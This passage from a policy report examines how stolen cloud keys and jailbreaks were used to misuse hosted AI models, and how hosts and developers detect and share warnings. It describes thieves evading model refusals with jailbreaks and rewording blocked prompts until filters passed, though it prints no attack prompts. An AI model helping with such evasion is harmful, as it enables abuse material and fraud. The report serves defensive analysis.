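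OpenAI could compare labels across customers, but it would need alerts from at least two of them to find a connection. Suppose an attacker steals keys from three companies and sends 100 requests through each, with the 3% flag rate from the earlier example. If an alert requires five flags, each company's system has an 18% chance of raising one. The chance of at least two alerts is 3 × 0.18² × 0.82 + 0.18³, or about 9%. A party that saw all 300 requests together could set its threshold at nine flags, with about as few false alarms, and would catch the attacker about 55% of the time.

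OpenAI may be able to do better than 9% by using information below the alert threshold. It treats classifier outputs as metadata rather than customer content, and zero data retention excludes only the content from its logs, so it could add up single flags from many customers. But because it could not compare the wording of the prompts, it would first need another reason to group those three companies out of thousands, such as requests from the same network address.

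## Stolen cloud accounts used to run AI models

Thieves copy companies' access keys and use them to run AI models, often to sell the access to others. Sysdig, a cloud security company, named this LLMjacking in 2024, after the large language models (LLMs) the thieves run. These thefts are the best-documented cases for checking whether anyone notices misuse, because the account holder has a reason to complain and security companies publish what they find.

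### Sysdig's first reports

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes thieves who stole cloud credentials from a computer running outdated web software and tried them on Claude in Bedrock. Their software could test a credential against ten AI services, including Bedrock, Azure and Google's Vertex AI. During this testing they sent no real prompts, only requests that showed what each credential allowed. A content classifier would have had nothing to flag, so a host could have caught them only by noticing unusual account activity.

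Brucato also warned that such a theft could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. That figure, which news reports often repeat, is a worst-case calculation, not a bill that anyone received. At the time, Amazon let a customer process up to 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a minute with Claude 2, at an average price of $0.016 per thousand. A thief who ran at that limit all day in each of four regions would run up 500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080 in charges.

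Sysdig then monitored attackers' use of Bedrock for several months and counted more than 85,000 requests, according to its report *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*. On most days there were only hundreds. But 61,000 came within three hours on 11 July 2024, according to the copy of the report in the AI Incident Database. Most of the prompts were for role-play, CyberInsider reported, and some users were in countries such as Russia, where the big technology companies restrict access to their models.

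Sysdig noticed these attacks because it was looking for them. Brucato's report doesn't mention any response from Amazon or Anthropic, so it is better evidence of what thieves do than of how cloud hosts respond.

### Permiso's bait key

Permiso, another security company, first saw a thief use a client's Bedrock account in February 2024. Several more cases followed, and almost all began with a key that the client had accidentally published on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. None of these clients had switched on logging of prompts and answers, so Permiso could see that strangers were using the models but could not tell what for.

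In June, Permiso set up its own account with full logging and deliberately published the key, according to its report *When AI Gets Hijacked*.

| Date in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 June | Permiso publishes the key, and strangers try it within minutes. Amazon spots the exposed key and emails a warning. |
| 1 August | Amazon sends a second warning and places the key under a quarantine, which does not cover Bedrock. |
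| 5 August | One user's requests rise into the thousands. |
| 6 August | Amazon cuts off the account's use of Bedrock and notifies Permiso. |
| 15 August | Permiso meets Anthropic and hands over the logs. |
| 21 August | Permiso meets Amazon and hands over the logs. |
| 3 September | Anthropic confirms that it knows of the jailbreak techniques and is working on fixes. |
| 2 October | Amazon extends the quarantine to Bedrock. |

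The logs recorded more than 75,000 successful requests over two days, almost all from one network address in Moldova. Someone was apparently running a sexual role-play service that passed its users' messages to Claude through Permiso's account, using jailbreaks to get around the model's refusals. A small share of the conversations involved the sexual abuse of children. Permiso never identified the service.

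The experiment cost Permiso $3,500, according to Krebs on Security (2024), the website of the journalist Brian Krebs. Most of that was for the chat service's requests, which worked out at a little under five cents each.

Amazon stopped the misuse 42 days after strangers first used the key and about 35 hours after the surge began. The 35-hour figure better reflects how quickly Amazon reacted to heavy use. But Amazon had known since the first day that the key was public, and for six weeks anyone who found it could try it on Bedrock.

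Permiso and Amazon gave Krebs different accounts of the response. Ian Ahl of Permiso said Amazon's restrictions on the exposed key did nothing to protect Bedrock. Amazon said it notified the researchers, who "opted not to take action", and then ended the abuse by restricting the account further. Both accounts fit the dates, since the quarantine of 1 August left Bedrock open until the block of 6 August.

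Anthropic got the prompts from Permiso nine days after Amazon's block. Permiso's timeline records no contact between Amazon and Anthropic about the case. Anthropic could use the logs to work on its model's defences. Amazon confirmed that the jailbreaks were not specific to its version of Claude, so they would probably have worked on other hosts too.

### What one bait account can show

The experiment proves that Amazon's quarantine had a gap. On 1 August, Amazon knew the key was exposed and restricted it, but the key could still be used to run models. One account is enough to show this because Amazon applied a standard policy, and its change to that policy in October confirms the gap.

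The 35 hours are much weaker evidence because they are a single measurement. Amazon might have blocked the next account in two hours or missed it altogether. Researchers would need many accounts of different kinds, or Amazon's own records, to estimate how quickly it usually blocks them.

Permiso also did not act as a careful customer would. Amazon complained that the researchers had "ignored fundamental security best practices", and a real company that read the email of 25 June could have cancelled the key that day. The complaint is fair about how long the misuse lasted, but less convincing about the quarantine, which exists for customers who miss the email.

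The bait account had no staff doing ordinary work. This may have made the thief easier to spot, because any heavy use was unusual, or harder, because Amazon had no normal use to compare it with. Permiso had also left the key in a place that Amazon searches. If a thief copies a key from a private computer, as in Sysdig's first case, Amazon gets no such early warning.

The content is also a skewed sample. Permiso found that some resellers' software checks whether an account logs its prompts and avoids accounts that do. The people who used the bait account either hadn't checked for logging or didn't mind it, and a thief writing malicious software might be more careful. We can't tell from the experiment what share of stolen access goes to sex chat.

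One finding does have support from Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild*, which describes a similar test with leaked keys. The first attempts to use the keys came after 17 minutes on average and 9 minutes at the fastest, so an email warning would have to reach someone within minutes to arrive before them.

### Storm-2139: a case the host found

In Microsoft's best-known case, its own AI incident team discovered in July 2024 that someone was using a customer's stolen key to make sexualised images of celebrities, as the company recounted in May 2025. The team cancelled the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board, and the company began a wider investigation.

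Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that thieves stole keys from multiple customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and used them to run DALL-E, OpenAI's image model, on Azure and make thousands of harmful images. Microsoft gives no exact count of requests. The misuse occurred in July and August 2024, according to ChannelE2E's *Microsoft Sues Hackers Over Alleged Use Of Breached Azure OpenAI Services*.

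Microsoft acted quickly once it knew about the first key. But its description of the case leaves out how long the thief had been using it before that Friday, so this doesn't show how fast Microsoft detects such theft.

A host that stores prompts and outputs can learn from them how people misuse its service. According to the complaint, Microsoft stored all prompts and outputs from its OpenAI service for up to 30 days, except for exempt customers. Its analysts studied the thieves' prompts and saw blocked requests being reworded until one passed. The analysts concluded that the users knew they were evading the rules. In the Bedrock cases that Permiso investigated for clients, only Amazon could have studied the prompts this way, and there is no sign that it did.

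Microsoft sued seven unidentified users of the stolen access, and three of them apparently made nothing that broke its rules. A classifier looking for harmful images would probably have missed those three. To catch them, someone would have to notice that the requests didn't come from the customer.

As the host, Microsoft could also connect thefts from different customers, who could each see only their own accounts. In December 2024, it sued ten unidentified people, and a court let it seize a website the group relied on. Masada wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that Microsoft hoped to use the site to identify who was behind the tools and learn how they made money.

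The seizure led members of the group to blame one another, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the network Storm-2139 and divides it into people who built the tools, people who supplied them with stolen access, and people who made the images. Microsoft was preparing to refer members to the police in several countries.

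The complaint lists OpenAI among the companies that the defendants set out to harm. In its announcements, Microsoft does not say whether it told OpenAI about the stolen keys or the prompts that got past the safeguards. Google also had an interest, because one defendant allegedly had a version of the group's software that worked with Google's cloud and what appeared to be stolen Google keys. A user whom Microsoft cut off might therefore have been able to continue on Google's cloud.

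### Faster thefts in 2025 and 2026

Later thefts were much larger. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2026) reported on cases handled by Mandiant, the Google unit that companies call in after a break-in. The cases involved several cloud and model providers and victims in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region, according to Sugue (2026) in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*.

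Some victims incurred more than $100,000 of fraudulent charges in a single day, and the total at some organisations reached $1 million "before access was revoked", according to findings quoted in *LLMjacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026). The quoted phrase doesn't specify who revoked the access, and the article doesn't name the hosts or say who noticed first. The cases therefore show how much a theft can cost, but not how well any one host responds.

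*LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) reports a case involving more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. The victim's bill was nearly $1 million. If all of it came from those requests, each cost about two dollars, roughly forty times as much as in Permiso's experiment. But some of the charges may have built up before or after the eight hours.

Google's researchers linked this thief to a service that sells unlimited use of AI models for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate plan. Such services pool stolen keys from many victims, so one subscriber's requests could be spread over many accounts. That makes it harder for any one victim to follow what the subscriber is doing.

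A thief can also move too fast for any person to respond. In a May 2026 case investigated by the security company CrowdStrike, an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests to a cloud AI service in two minutes (Business Standard, 2026). The service had blocked the intruder from using the models until the intruder gained wider permissions in the victim's account.

Even a security team that reads its alerts within five minutes would miss a burst like that. A limit on the number of requests works even if no one notices the theft. Microsoft's limit of 40 requests a minute for Claude Opus 4.8 would have let through at most 80 in two minutes.

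Customers can also block misuse in advance. Wiz found that in November 2024, an attacker with stolen keys tried to run Bedrock models in several companies' accounts and failed because the companies had rules forbidding it. The rules blocked the attacker even though the attacker controlled accounts with wide permissions. Intruders can gain such permissions quickly. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that in a November 2025 case observed by Sysdig, an attacker used leaked credentials to take full control of an Amazon account in eight minutes and also misused Bedrock.

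### Why the account holder may notice first

The account holder normally pays for what the thief uses. AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, part of a catalogue of attacks on its cloud, says the compromised account's holder would be responsible for the charges. If a company's bill for AI models jumps from $50 to $1,750 a day, its managers can find out in an hour whether anyone has started a new project. To the host, the same jump could look like a customer's product becoming popular, and the host earns money from the extra use.

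Customers who don't check their bill until the end of the month are slow to notice that someone is misusing their account. Amazon lets customers set up alerts for unusual charges, but an alert is useful only if its threshold suits the customer. An extra $1,750 a day would alarm a small firm but might go unnoticed at a bank that spends $100,000 a day.

In March 2026, attackers stole an API key from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and used $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks before anyone realised (Woollacott, 2026, *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*). A model developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill that might have revealed the theft. The heavy use probably also looked normal, because METR's evaluations can take a lot of computing.

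The credits came from a developer rather than a cloud catalogue, so the case isn't evidence about Amazon, Google or Microsoft. But it suggests a risk for customers who get free credit from their hosts, and for large customers whose ordinary use could hide a theft of this size.

Amazon's search for exposed keys gave the first warning in Permiso's experiment, and Microsoft's own team found Storm-2139. These are the two cases with the fullest records, and in neither was the bill the first sign. Both come from organisations that were looking for misuse, however. A customer that finds a theft on its bill may cancel the key and ask for a refund, so published cases probably understate how often thefts are discovered this way.

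### Why missing logs hamper an investigation

A cloud bill can show that someone used Claude heavily on a particular day, but not whether they used it to write erotica or malicious software. Amazon's standard activity log adds the time, model and network address of each request, but leaves out prompts and answers. In 2024, Bedrock recorded those only if the customer had switched on a separate log.

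A customer that turns on prompt logging only after discovering a theft can't recover the earlier prompts. Without them, it can't tell whether the thief was planning an attack on someone who needs a warning. If the host suspects the customer of producing child abuse material, the customer can't use the prompts to show that the requests were nothing like its own work. It also can't pass on any jailbreak the thief used to the model's developer.

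Permiso could give Anthropic working examples only because it had prepared for the theft. Its earlier clients, who were real victims, had nothing to send. The alerts that OpenAI and Anthropic now offer some customers could partly solve this problem, because those customers keep their content.

Storing the log costs money and creates another copy of any confidential text that staff put in their prompts. But Ahl told Krebs that logging is "actually a deterrent" because at least some thieves avoid accounts that have it. Turning it on therefore gives a customer some protection even if nobody reads the log, although the thief may just move on to another victim.

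### What the hosts have changed

Amazon made the clearest change on 2 October 2024, when its quarantine for exposed keys began blocking requests to Bedrock models and sign-ups for new models. If this rule had applied on 1 August, the surge four days later would have failed. The rule helps only if Amazon knows that a key has leaked, so it would not have stopped the theft described in Sysdig's first report.

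Under its 2026 retention rules, Amazon keeps the prompts sent to some models on Bedrock. If a thief uses one of these models, such as Claude Fable, Amazon's reviewers can normally read the prompts even if the victim logs nothing. Amazon doesn't keep prompts sent to Claude Opus 4.8, so without the victim's logs an investigator couldn't read them, the same problem Permiso had with its first clients.

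Microsoft blocked the methods Storm-2139 used to get past its filters and helped the affected customers improve their security. It has said less about whether it now detects stolen keys sooner. In the complaint, Microsoft noted that keys were the default way to log in to most Azure services and advised customers to use Entra ID instead for serious work. Claude Mythos customers are now required to use Entra ID.

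No public case involving Google Cloud has a timeline as detailed as Permiso's, so it is hard to link any change in Google's defences to a particular theft. Google's November report was mainly a warning to customers. Google expects thieves to favour stolen AI access over their older practice of mining cryptocurrency on victims' computers, and to search for exposed keys with increasingly automated tools.

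## Warnings passed between cloud companies and model developers

Few public cases show one AI company warning another about misuse. Microsoft gave the two best-known warnings, both to OpenAI. In both cases, the suspects were apparently using OpenAI's own service rather than a model bought through Azure. Microsoft has not said whether it told OpenAI about Storm-2139. Permiso, not Amazon, gave Anthropic the prompts from the bait account.

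### State-linked hackers in 2024

Microsoft's security staff collected evidence of AI use from computers they already associated with some of the hacking groups they track, and passed it to OpenAI. They track these groups by the computers, network addresses and online identities the groups use. They were following more than 300 groups, 160 of them tied to governments, when Microsoft published *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024).

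OpenAI closed the accounts it could link to five groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the groups mostly used its models to look up public information, translate, find errors in code and do simple programming. The Russian group, which Microsoft ties to military intelligence, asked about satellite communications and radar.

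Some groups also asked for help with deceptive emails, but an engineering student could have sent many of the other requests, so a classifier that scored only the content would have had little to flag. Microsoft knew who was asking, and OpenAI needed that information to recognize the requests as part of a spying operation.

The case shows that a warning can lead to account closures, but neither company published how many accounts were involved or how long after the warning they were closed.

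Microsoft also announced principles for later cases. If it detects a hacking group using another provider's AI, it will "promptly notify the service provider and share relevant data" so that the provider can check the finding and apply its own policies. If the group is using Microsoft's AI services, Microsoft will disrupt the group, for instance by disabling its accounts.

Microsoft's pledge to notify other providers would seem to apply if a group it tracks used Claude in Foundry, because Anthropic runs Claude there. Microsoft itself runs GPT in Foundry, so if the group used GPT, Microsoft could close the account without telling OpenAI. Microsoft also promises to exchange information regularly with other "stakeholders", which could include OpenAI, but it sets no deadline.

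The principles cover the state groups, organised manipulators and criminal syndicates that Microsoft tracks, so they would probably not cover a lone fraudster with a new Azure account.

### The DeepSeek warning

In autumn 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people they thought might be linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, using OpenAI's API to take a large amount of data out of its models. Microsoft told OpenAI, and both companies were investigating by late January 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025).

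The suspected purpose was distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but OpenAI's terms restrict what others may do with its outputs. The people involved might also have been trying to bypass OpenAI's limits on how much data one user could obtain.

Bloomberg's account of the warning comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter. Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI said it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models", but did not mention Microsoft's warning in the statement Bloomberg quoted. Bloomberg did not report when Microsoft gave the warning, how its researchers saw the activity, or whether OpenAI closed any accounts.

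Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and main cloud supplier, so it had unusually good reasons to help OpenAI. A rival that copied OpenAI's models could reduce the value of Microsoft's investment, and the two companies already worked together on security. A cloud company that only lists a small developer's model in its catalogue would have less to lose and might not know whom to contact.

Microsoft also needed OpenAI's help in these cases, because OpenAI controlled the accounts. When a customer misuses a model that the host runs, the host can suspend the customer by itself, so it has less reason to tell the developer. But the developer could use the information to fix its safeguards or look for the same person elsewhere.

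### Anthropic's warnings to cloud companies

Anthropic has also described sharing information with cloud companies. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Those accounts had exchanged more than 16 million prompts and answers with the model, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

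The companies bought access from resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. These networks spread their requests across Anthropic's own API and other companies' clouds. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with cloud companies, other AI developers and the authorities. An indicator might be a network address that many of the fake accounts share. In some of the three cases, "industry partners" had seen the same people on their own platforms and helped Anthropic confirm who they were. Anthropic did not say whether these partners included a host.

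It is unclear how Anthropic learned about the traffic on other clouds. It could have seen requests to Claude in Foundry, where it runs the model. On Bedrock, it received no prompts at the time, so it would have needed account information from Amazon or evidence from the resellers' networks. The count of 16 million exchanges may therefore leave out some that took place on the clouds.

Among the best clues were the payment methods DeepSeek's accounts shared and the coordinated timing of their requests, neither of which appeared in the prompts. Anthropic would need the cloud company's help to find two cloud accounts paid for with the same card.

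Warnings also need to arrive quickly. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. After Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A host that received a list of suspicious behaviour a week later might have been looking for the wrong pattern.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by the AI industry, runs a more formal channel. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, including all three hosts and the two developers whose models Google treats as Advanced AI. All six signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Neither SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, nor any start-up is a member.

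Sharing under the agreement is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and other ways past a model's safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them
- dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

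Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including better detection of misuse and "threat actor profiling".

If an Amazon reviewer finds a new way past Claude's safeguards on Bedrock, the agreement gives Amazon a place to report it, and Anthropic may use the report to fix the model. Amazon would still have to leave the customer's prompt out of the report.

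### Whether members can report a suspicious customer

The agreement mainly covers techniques and weaknesses, but it also covers information about some of the people who use them. The Forum gives "potential threat actors" as an example of threat information. It has not published the agreement, and its summaries do not specify whether the agreement allows sharing customers' names.

A warning about a thief who runs Claude with a stolen key seems to qualify for sharing, because the thief has gained unauthorised access to a model. A warning about someone who uses a jailbreak to ask how to make a virus more dangerous probably qualifies too, because a jailbreak is an attempt to manipulate the model. In both cases, a member could share the technique or network address without naming the account holder.

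A customer who uses a paid account to write fake letters from a bank fits the agreement less easily. The customer has permission to use the model and may not need a jailbreak. The Forum also describes the agreement as narrow and intended for serious risks to national security and public safety. Ordinary fraud could do a great deal of harm without meeting that description.

### Evidence that companies use the agreement

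In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared collections of jailbreaks, improved safety procedures and information about security weaknesses. According to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

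In May, the Forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It did not say how many reports members had shared, or give an example of a member closing an account because of a report. Its statements are good evidence that members exchange techniques, but weak evidence that they warn each other about customers.

The most specific known use of information sharing through the Forum is to detect distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun doing this, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). But the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, has said that members had to be cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes his testimony as evidence that fear of competition law discourages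 companies from collaborating.

The two accounts are compatible. OpenAI could tell Google what a distillation campaign looks like without the companies agreeing on how to respond. Google could then search its own traffic and decide whether to ban anyone.

### Counting the public cases

The disclosures discussed above, published from February 2024 to February 2026, describe nine operations. One of the disclosures is a news report, because neither Microsoft nor OpenAI announced the DeepSeek warning.

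| Disclosure | Operations | Ran through another company's cloud? | Warnings between a host and a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI, February 2024 | 5 | Not stated | Microsoft warned OpenAI |
| Bloomberg, January 2025 | 1 | Not stated | Microsoft warned OpenAI |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 3 | Yes for the resellers' networks, but not stated for each operation | Anthropic shared indicators with unnamed cloud companies |

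Microsoft warned OpenAI in six of the nine cases. Anthropic said it shares indicators with cloud hosts as part of its general response to distillation, so anywhere from none to all three of the operations it disclosed may have led to such a warning. No disclosure links a particular operation to a named outside cloud.

These cases were chosen because they involve sharing or distillation, so six out of nine is not an estimate of how often companies warn each other. The count also leaves out the wider threat reports that AI companies published in 2025 and 2026. Those reports would not give a reliable rate either, because companies choose which cases to publish.

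Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas ranging from cyberattacks to biological misuse. Anthropic describes them as its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. It says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". An industry partner could be a cloud company, another developer or a security company.

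Apart from one distillation case, the operations used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic normally receives no prompts when Amazon or Google runs those models. Its investigators can learn about misuse on those clouds from outside tips, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists "intelligence partners" among its sources of leads. Anthropic's reports probably still contain fewer cases from Amazon's Bedrock than from the services Anthropic runs itself.

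A cloud host may have received a warning even if a report doesn't mention the host. The public learned of Microsoft's warning about DeepSeek only because people told reporters about it anonymously. Companies may keep a warning private to protect a customer's identity or to avoid alerting a suspect.

### Competition law as a reason for silence

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop their own AI models, so they may compete with the developers whose models they sell. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition, and companies that break it can face government action and private lawsuits.

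In April 2026, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted America to be an AI giant but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In 2024, the department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on how competitors could work together, so a company lawyer asked to approve a call to a rival had less official guidance to rely on.

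*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that Anthropic has asked regulators to explain what safety cooperation the law allows. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) makes a similar request to Congress and also asks for clarity about export controls.

There are good answers to legal objections against passing on a simple warning. In 2014, the two US competition agencies said that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Congress passed a law protecting some of that sharing the next year. Even a Just Security article that calls for a new AI law accepts that existing law presumably permits some sharing about AI security risks.

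Much of the public argument concerns a joint slowdown of AI development rather than the passing of warnings. A lawsuit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to such a slowdown, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The Trump administration has dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

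Those objections are weak when Amazon tells Anthropic that an account appears to be testing ways to get around Claude's safeguards. The warning needn't contain prices or business plans, and it doesn't limit what either company sells. Miller argues more generally in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies already have more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests.

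The risk increases if Amazon, Google and Microsoft agree on a punishment, such as refusing any customer that one of them has banned. A customer banned by mistake could then lose access to all three clouds and might call the arrangement a boycott. It would be safer for each company to check the warning and make its own decision, as Microsoft's 2024 principles provide.

Companies can ask the Justice Department for its opinion on proposed conduct through a programme it restarted in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026). Such reviews often take months, an objection raised in Just Security. That is too slow for a warning about a single stolen key, but a host could ask once about a standing procedure for warnings and then use it for years.

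### What a proposed exemption would cover

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in July 2026 to remove some of the uncertainty. Under the bill, companies could exchange information in good faith about listed AI security risks without breaking antitrust law. The Just Security article supports the bill, and its writers' organisation, the Law Reform Institute, advised the sponsors on it.

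The list includes help with biological or cyber weapons, distillation by companies from certain foreign countries, and serious loss of human control over an AI system. It also includes unauthorised use of a model, but only if the use benefits one of those countries or creates a substantial risk of another listed harm. A warning about a planned attack on a power grid would probably qualify, but one about the role-play service that used Permiso's stolen key probably wouldn't.

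A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. It would also need internal controls on information it received. For example, Google couldn't use a warning about an Anthropic customer to offer that customer a discount on Gemini.

The information-sharing exemption would not permit boycotts. A separate exemption covers agreements to limit the use of AI, which might include a joint ban on a dangerous customer, but the companies would have to notify the Justice Department before acting.

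The bill would allow companies to share information but not require them to. It also deals only with antitrust law, so a host that had promised not to share a customer's prompts with anyone would still have to keep that promise.

### Customer confidentiality and other reasons

When the cloud company runs the model, confidentiality is probably a larger obstacle to sharing warnings than competition law. A bank would still worry about Amazon sharing its prompts with Anthropic, even if this happened only when a classifier flagged them by mistake.

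A host can share less revealing information. Amazon's terms already let it give developers usage information. A Just Security article cites a proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that companies share account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and "hashed prompts" to combat distillation.

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text. Two companies that receive the same prompt get the same code, so they can find the match without exchanging the prompt. But changing one word normally produces a completely different code, so an attacker who sends 200 variants of a prompt would leave 200 codes that a simple comparison would not connect.

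Hashes don't remove every privacy concern. Someone who guesses what a short prompt said can hash the guess and see whether it matches. Network addresses and account details may also identify a person. A host would still need to check its contracts and data protection duties before sending any of this data.

Companies also worry that sharing a warning could harm them. The Frontier Model Forum says members will share less if they fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or losing ground to competitors. It wants voluntary sharing kept separate from reports required by statute, so that a company doesn't create a reporting duty by telling another company about a problem. The Forum's members would benefit from that separation, but the concern is reasonable, because a host might otherwise wait for its lawyers to settle every detail before warning a developer about a live attack.

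Too many warnings could also be a problem. If the single host in the earlier example sent the developer the name of every account it flagged for review, it would disclose the names of about 800 innocent customers and could make the few important warnings easy to miss. The host would need to investigate first, which takes time and, for many models, requires content that it hasn't kept.

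## What US and EU law requires of hosts and developers

No US or EU law requires a cloud host to report every misuse of the models it sells. Existing reporting duties cover particular harms, and most fall on the developer, even when only the host can see what happened.

| Law | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US child abuse material law | Online service providers, including hosts | Actual knowledge of an apparent offence | National Center for Missing and Exploited Children | As soon as reasonably possible |
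| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Discovery of a critical safety incident | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are at risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers | A finding that a critical safety incident occurred | New York's financial regulator | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | Knowledge of a serious incident | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
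| EU Digital Services Act | Hosting services, possibly including model hosts | Information suggesting a crime that threatens life or safety | Police or courts of the country concerned | Promptly |

### The US duty to report child abuse material

The clearest duty on hosts comes from section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code. Providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of it (Counsel Stack, *Reporting requirements of providers*). Amazon tells Bedrock customers in its terms that it may report such material, but the statute requires it to do so once it knows of the material.

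Until 2018, the section named electronic communication services and remote computing services. The U.S. *CyberTipline Modernization Act of 2018* replaced both names with "providers", which a separate definition still limits to those two services. A remote computing service offers storage or processing to the public over a network, which fairly describes Bedrock. It also describes Anthropic when Anthropic runs Claude itself, as in Foundry. When Amazon runs Claude, Anthropic receives no content and normally has nothing to report.

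The reporting duty mainly covers images and video. Federal law defines child pornography as a visual depiction, including computer-made images that look just like a real child. Since 2024, providers have also had to report apparent child sex trafficking and attempts to entice a child into sex. Written role-play mostly falls outside these categories. A small share of the chats on Permiso's bait account involved the sexual abuse of children, but if they included no images and no real child, a host that read them would probably have had no duty to report them.

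The provider chooses which details to include in a report. If a visitor to the travel agency's chat assistant uploaded an illegal image, Amazon could name only the agency, and the police would have to ask the agency who the visitor was.

A provider with at least 100 million monthly users faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first knowing failure to report and up to $1 million for a later one, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*. The limits for smaller providers are $600,000 and $850,000. Providers must also preserve what they report for a year, so a host can't delete the material after its usual 30 days.

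### Why knowing does not mean having to search

Section 2258A requires providers to report illegal images they find, but it does not require them to monitor their users or scan content.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution explains much of this. It restricts searches by the government, but not searches that a private company chooses to make. If Congress ordered Amazon to scan every image, a defendant could argue that Amazon had searched on the government's behalf without a warrant, and a court might exclude the evidence. In *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), a federal appeals court rejected that argument about AOL, an internet company that scanned its users' email. The court held that a duty to report does not by itself turn a company into a government agent. A defendant would have a much stronger argument if the law required the company to scan.

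It is less clear when an automated result counts as "actual knowledge". Many companies compare uploads with digital fingerprints of images that a person has already confirmed as illegal, so a match is good evidence that the upload is illegal. A classifier's score for a newly generated image is weaker evidence, and the image may not have been seen by any employee. Since June, Amazon's terms have let its staff check images flagged this way, and Amazon would have actual knowledge of any illegal image they opened.

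A host has to report only what it knows about, so a host that looks harder has more to report. This probably does little to discourage hosts from looking for child abuse images, which no large company wants on its machines. The discouragement could be stronger if lawmakers created a similar duty for fraud, which is common and harder to recognise.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, deals with disasters involving the most powerful models. It applies to "frontier developers", defined as those who have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

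Serving Claude on Bedrock does not bring Amazon under SB 53, because running copies of a model is not training it. Google is almost certainly a frontier developer because it trains Gemini. But SB 53 requires a developer to report only incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", so it does not require Google to report an incident involving Claude on Google Cloud.

The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

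- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or changes or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
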